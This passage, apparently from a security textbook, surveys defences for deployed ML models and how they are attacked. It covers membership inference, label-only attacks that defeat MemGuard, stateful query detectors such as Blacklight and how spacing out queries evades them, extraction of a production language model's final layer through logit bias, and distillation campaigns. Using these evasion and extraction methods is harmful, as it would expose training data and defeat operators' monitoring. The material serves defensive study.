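- Two forms of self-supervised learning, which learn mostly from unlabelled pictures, hardly memorised wrong labels. With unusual pictures from another collection, an attack on the model's internal encoder found up to 65%.

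The fifth defence, RelaxLoss, which stops the training loss from falling too low, also exposed at least 30% of its planted pictures. With 88% accuracy and a privacy budget above 3,000, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five, which was slightly less accurate. With 91% accuracy and a privacy budget above 100 million, DP-SGD still leaked less than a fifth as much as any informal defence of similar accuracy. The study covers one dataset, but it is good evidence that a new defence should have to beat well-tuned private training. Even DP-SGD stopped giving reasonable protection at about 92% accuracy, possibly because a model can classify rare pictures correctly only by memorising similar ones.

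A budget of 100 million guarantees nothing, so it can't explain the low leakage. The protection may be real and the proof too pessimistic for ordinary attackers. The proof covers an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, and in earlier experiments that Steinke and colleagues cite, its bound was close to exact for such an attacker. An outsider sees only the final model. Alternatively, attacks on final models may still be weak. Steinke and colleagues found much less leakage when their auditor could see only the final model, particularly after they added more ordinary training data, and they consider both explanations plausible.

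Clipping may provide most of the protection when there is so little noise. Experiments could test this, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control, a model trained with clipping alone. Until someone settles the question, a model with a budget of 8 or more is in roughly the same position as an adversarially trained one, because a better attack could show that either is less secure than earlier tests suggested. The hospital could reasonably choose such a model if a smaller budget made its risk estimates too inaccurate to use, but it should report the audit results alongside the budget and repeat the audit when stronger attacks appear.

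## Restricting and monitoring queries

A developer can't add differential privacy to a finished model, but an operator can change what the service returns and monitor queries for suspicious patterns. Both measures are easy to add, but neither changes the model's parameters, so an attacker who gets around them can still extract information about the training data or use adversarial examples.

### Returning less

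Rounding the scores is the simplest restriction. In the earlier example of measuring a slope, the loss was 0.172 with one colour value raised and 0.168 with it lowered, giving scores of 0.842 and 0.845. If the service rounds to the nearest tenth, both scores become 0.8 and the measured slope is zero. This is another case of gradient masking, and the attacker can respond by taking larger steps or switching to HopSkipJump, which needs only labels but more queries.

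Rounding protects even less against membership inference. In the LiRA example, the average log-odds were 4.0 for reference models trained on the record and 1.5 for those trained without it, which correspond to scores of 0.98 and 0.82. Rounded to the nearest tenth, these are 1.0 and 0.8, so the difference is still visible.

*MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to the scores instead. It assumes the attacker feeds the scores to a classifier that labels records "member" or "non-member", and it searches for a small change to the scores that would fool such a classifier, in effect an adversarial example against the attacker. MemGuard adds this noise with a calculated probability and limits how far it distorts the scores. It was effective in the paper's own tests.

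### Membership inference from labels alone

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that an attacker can do without the scores. Their attack measures how much a record has to change before its label does:

1. Query the record. If the label is wrong, set the distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, use HopSkipJump to find the nearest input with a different label.
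3. Name the record as a member if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on a reference model.

The reasoning is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Its distance to the decision boundary is the log-odds of the score divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights. A score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, so if the norm is 2, the distance is 1.95. Ranking records by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected deep networks to behave similarly, and their results on CIFAR-100 support this. The query counts for the last two rows come from a CIFAR-10 experiment.

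| Attack | Answer used | Queries per record | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "member" if the label is right | Label | 1 | 83.5% |
| Confidence threshold | Scores | 1 | 88.1% |
| Distance to the boundary | Labels | About 2,500 | 88.0% |
| Distance, combined with shifted copies | Labels | About 12,500 | 89.2% |

At the prices of the time, 2,500 queries cost about $0.25. A cruder version of the label-only attack adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. It was the best label-only attack for attackers limited to fewer than 300 queries, and it also works on non-image records. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used it, with 10,000 queries per record, to test MemGuard.

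| Dataset | Label right or wrong | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Noise and labels, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score attack's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, but it never changes the label, so it had no effect on the label-only attack. The 50% should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who ignores the scores and checks one label does better. The score attacks in the original evaluation had been tuned on models without MemGuard, the same mistake that made many defences against adversarial examples look strong. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing the score attack with the one-label test. If the score attack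 does much worse, the defence has hidden the leak without removing it.

These models overfitted badly, since a one-label accuracy of 83.5% implies a gap of 67 points between training and test accuracy, far more than most deployed models have. Average accuracy can also mislead, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates. Withholding scores may therefore protect people better than the table suggests, but Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack on HAMP showed that it isn't safe to rely on this. For the hospital, replacing the risk score with "high" or "low" would force an attacker to send hundreds of queries per patient instead of one. A limit of 1,000 queries would still let the attacker test three patients using noise.

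### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Attacks that send hundreds of slightly different copies of one input leave a pattern that an operator can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It uses a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers, and stores these numbers by account. For each new picture, it computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the distance is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it.

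Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce a chosen error on CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged it 288 times, or once every 51 queries. This is about as often as possible for a method that needs 50 neighbouring queries. The best attack designed to evade the detector still triggered it 97 times. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would therefore need about a hundred accounts to produce one adversarial example, which is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

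Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that accounts are easy to get. Their detector keeps one store for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning anyone:

1. Group the colour values into bands 50 steps wide.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the picture, and turn the contents of each window into a hash, a number that reveals nothing obvious about them. A 32 by 32 colour picture gives 3,053 hashes.
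3. Keep the 50 highest as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the picture if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier picture.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, and none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The operator empties the store once a day, so an attacker could stop at every rejection and resume the next day, but the attack would then take about three years.

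### Spreading the queries apart

An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this to find how far apart their queries had to be. Their method sends several noisy copies of a picture, then increases the noise if too many are rejected and reduces it if few are, halving the range of possible noise levels each time. It then runs an ordinary attack at the smallest spacing that avoids too many rejections, and draws a new query whenever one is rejected.

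A rough calculation shows why this can work against Blacklight. If two pictures differ by 1 step in every colour value, about 2% of the values fall into a different band. A window of 20 values then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same, so about 33 of the 50 hashes match and Blacklight rejects the second picture. With a difference of 2 steps, which is well within a budget of 8, only about 22 hashes match and the picture passes.

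The table shows the results for four attacks on Blacklight, each with up to 100,000 queries per picture. All four had a success rate of 0% before the change. The query counts are averages over successful attempts.

| Attack | Error sought | CIFAR-10, after | Queries | ImageNet, after | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Chosen | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Any | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
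| HopSkipJump | Chosen | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | Any | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight did make the attacks more expensive. NES takes about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so the detector added about 600, which cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Combining two detectors didn't help much, since Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. An operator could hide rejections by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues point out that this might give the attacker a wrong label for an unaltered picture.

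Papers on newer detectors report better results. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested its detector against six spread-out attacks. It detected all six, within three queries on average, and none succeeded. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines the whole sequence of queries, on the theory that an attacker can disguise single queries but not the pattern they form. Attacks have improved too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected rival methods at least 95% of the time but detected none of the paper's own attacks. Blacklight had a perfect score until somebody designed an attack for it, so outsiders need to test the newer detectors with attacks designed for them too.

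### A million queries a day

A defender can respond to spread-out queries by making the detector stricter. Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight. Its false-positive rate on about a million ordinary pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries a day, plus one attack of 1,540 queries. At the normal setting, the detector wrongly rejects 2,000 legitimate queries. If it also catches a tenth of the attack queries, 154 of its 2,154 alarms (7%) are correct. At the strict setting, it raises 9,000 false alarms, so even if it caught every attack query, only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

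Banning accounts makes false alarms much more serious. If the honest queries come from 10,000 customers who send 100 each, and false alarms occur independently, the normal setting would ban 18% of them on the first day and the strict setting would ban 60%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate that a broad class of these detectors can reach, so better tuning can't remove the conflict altogether.

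False alarms also tend to affect the same customers repeatedly. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical frames, which any detector based on similarity would mistake for an attack. To address this, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check based on how the returned scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores should follow a pattern. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary frames to be independent of one another, which is doubtful when a scene changes slowly. They report detecting every attack they tried, including the spread-out kind, but with a false-positive rate of up to 6%, which is too high for automatic bans.

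### What the store reveals, and what it misses

A detector that stores each account's queries separately is easy to evade with several accounts. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks on Chen and colleagues' detector and succeeded at least 98% of the time. The attacks used from 2 accounts (Square Attack) to 21 (HopSkipJump).

A shared store prevents this but creates a new leak. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attacker who uploads a picture to a service protected by a detector like Blacklight. If the service rejects it, somebody else has already sent that picture. In a test with 1,000 pictures that other users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, this form of membership inference was right every time. If the hospital used such a detector to protect its training data, an outsider with a patient's exact record could find out whether a clinic had asked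 about her that day.

Neither kind of store helps against an attacker who sends very few queries. In a transfer attack, the target receives only the finished image, so the detector has no earlier queries to compare it with, and Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect such an attack. A membership test that uses scores may need only one query per record. These detectors could catch the label-only version because it uses HopSkipJump, so monitoring helps an operator who hides the scores more than one who returns them.

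### Recovering part of a language model

In one case, a restriction on answers did address the weakness. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial models through their public interfaces. This layer turns a list of perhaps 2,000 internal numbers into a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose there are five tokens and two internal numbers, and two prompts give the logits (1, 1, 3, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 5, 4, 7). The logits for any other prompt must be a weighted sum of these, such as (3, 2, 8, 7, 11). If an attacker collects logits for many prompts and finds that every new list is a weighted sum of the first 2,048, they have learned that the model has 2,048 internal numbers. They can also use the lists to work out the layer's weights, apart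 from an unknown mixing of its columns.

The services returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not all the logits. But they also let customers raise or lower the logit of any token, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could work out the full list of logits by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
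|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper proposes. These include removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. The last option only makes the attack about ten times as expensive, because an attacker can still find the logits by adjusting the bias until the chosen token changes. Removing logit bias blocks every version of the attack in the paper, though other settings might leak the same information.

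This restriction worked better than hiding scores from a membership attacker because the theft depended on one optional feature, while a classifier has to return at least a label. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the theft to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the stolen one. A more complete copy would be more dangerous because an attacker can use a stolen model to recover training data or craft adversarial examples (Wang and Luan, 2026, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*).

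### Copying a model's behaviour

A competitor without access to a model's parameters can still copy much of what the model can do by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so even a lifetime limit of 1,000 queries per account would have had little effect.

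In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including those three. Their joint advisory (2026) says the companies send requests through resellers and proxies, spread them over several providers so that no single provider sees the whole pattern, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. The evidence comes from the companies' competitors and a rival government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

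In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to the earlier campaigns would still have let 1.6 million exchanges through. Developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as much harder to block than direct attacks. If the original customers were using the service normally, their queries would contain nothing for a detector to flag.
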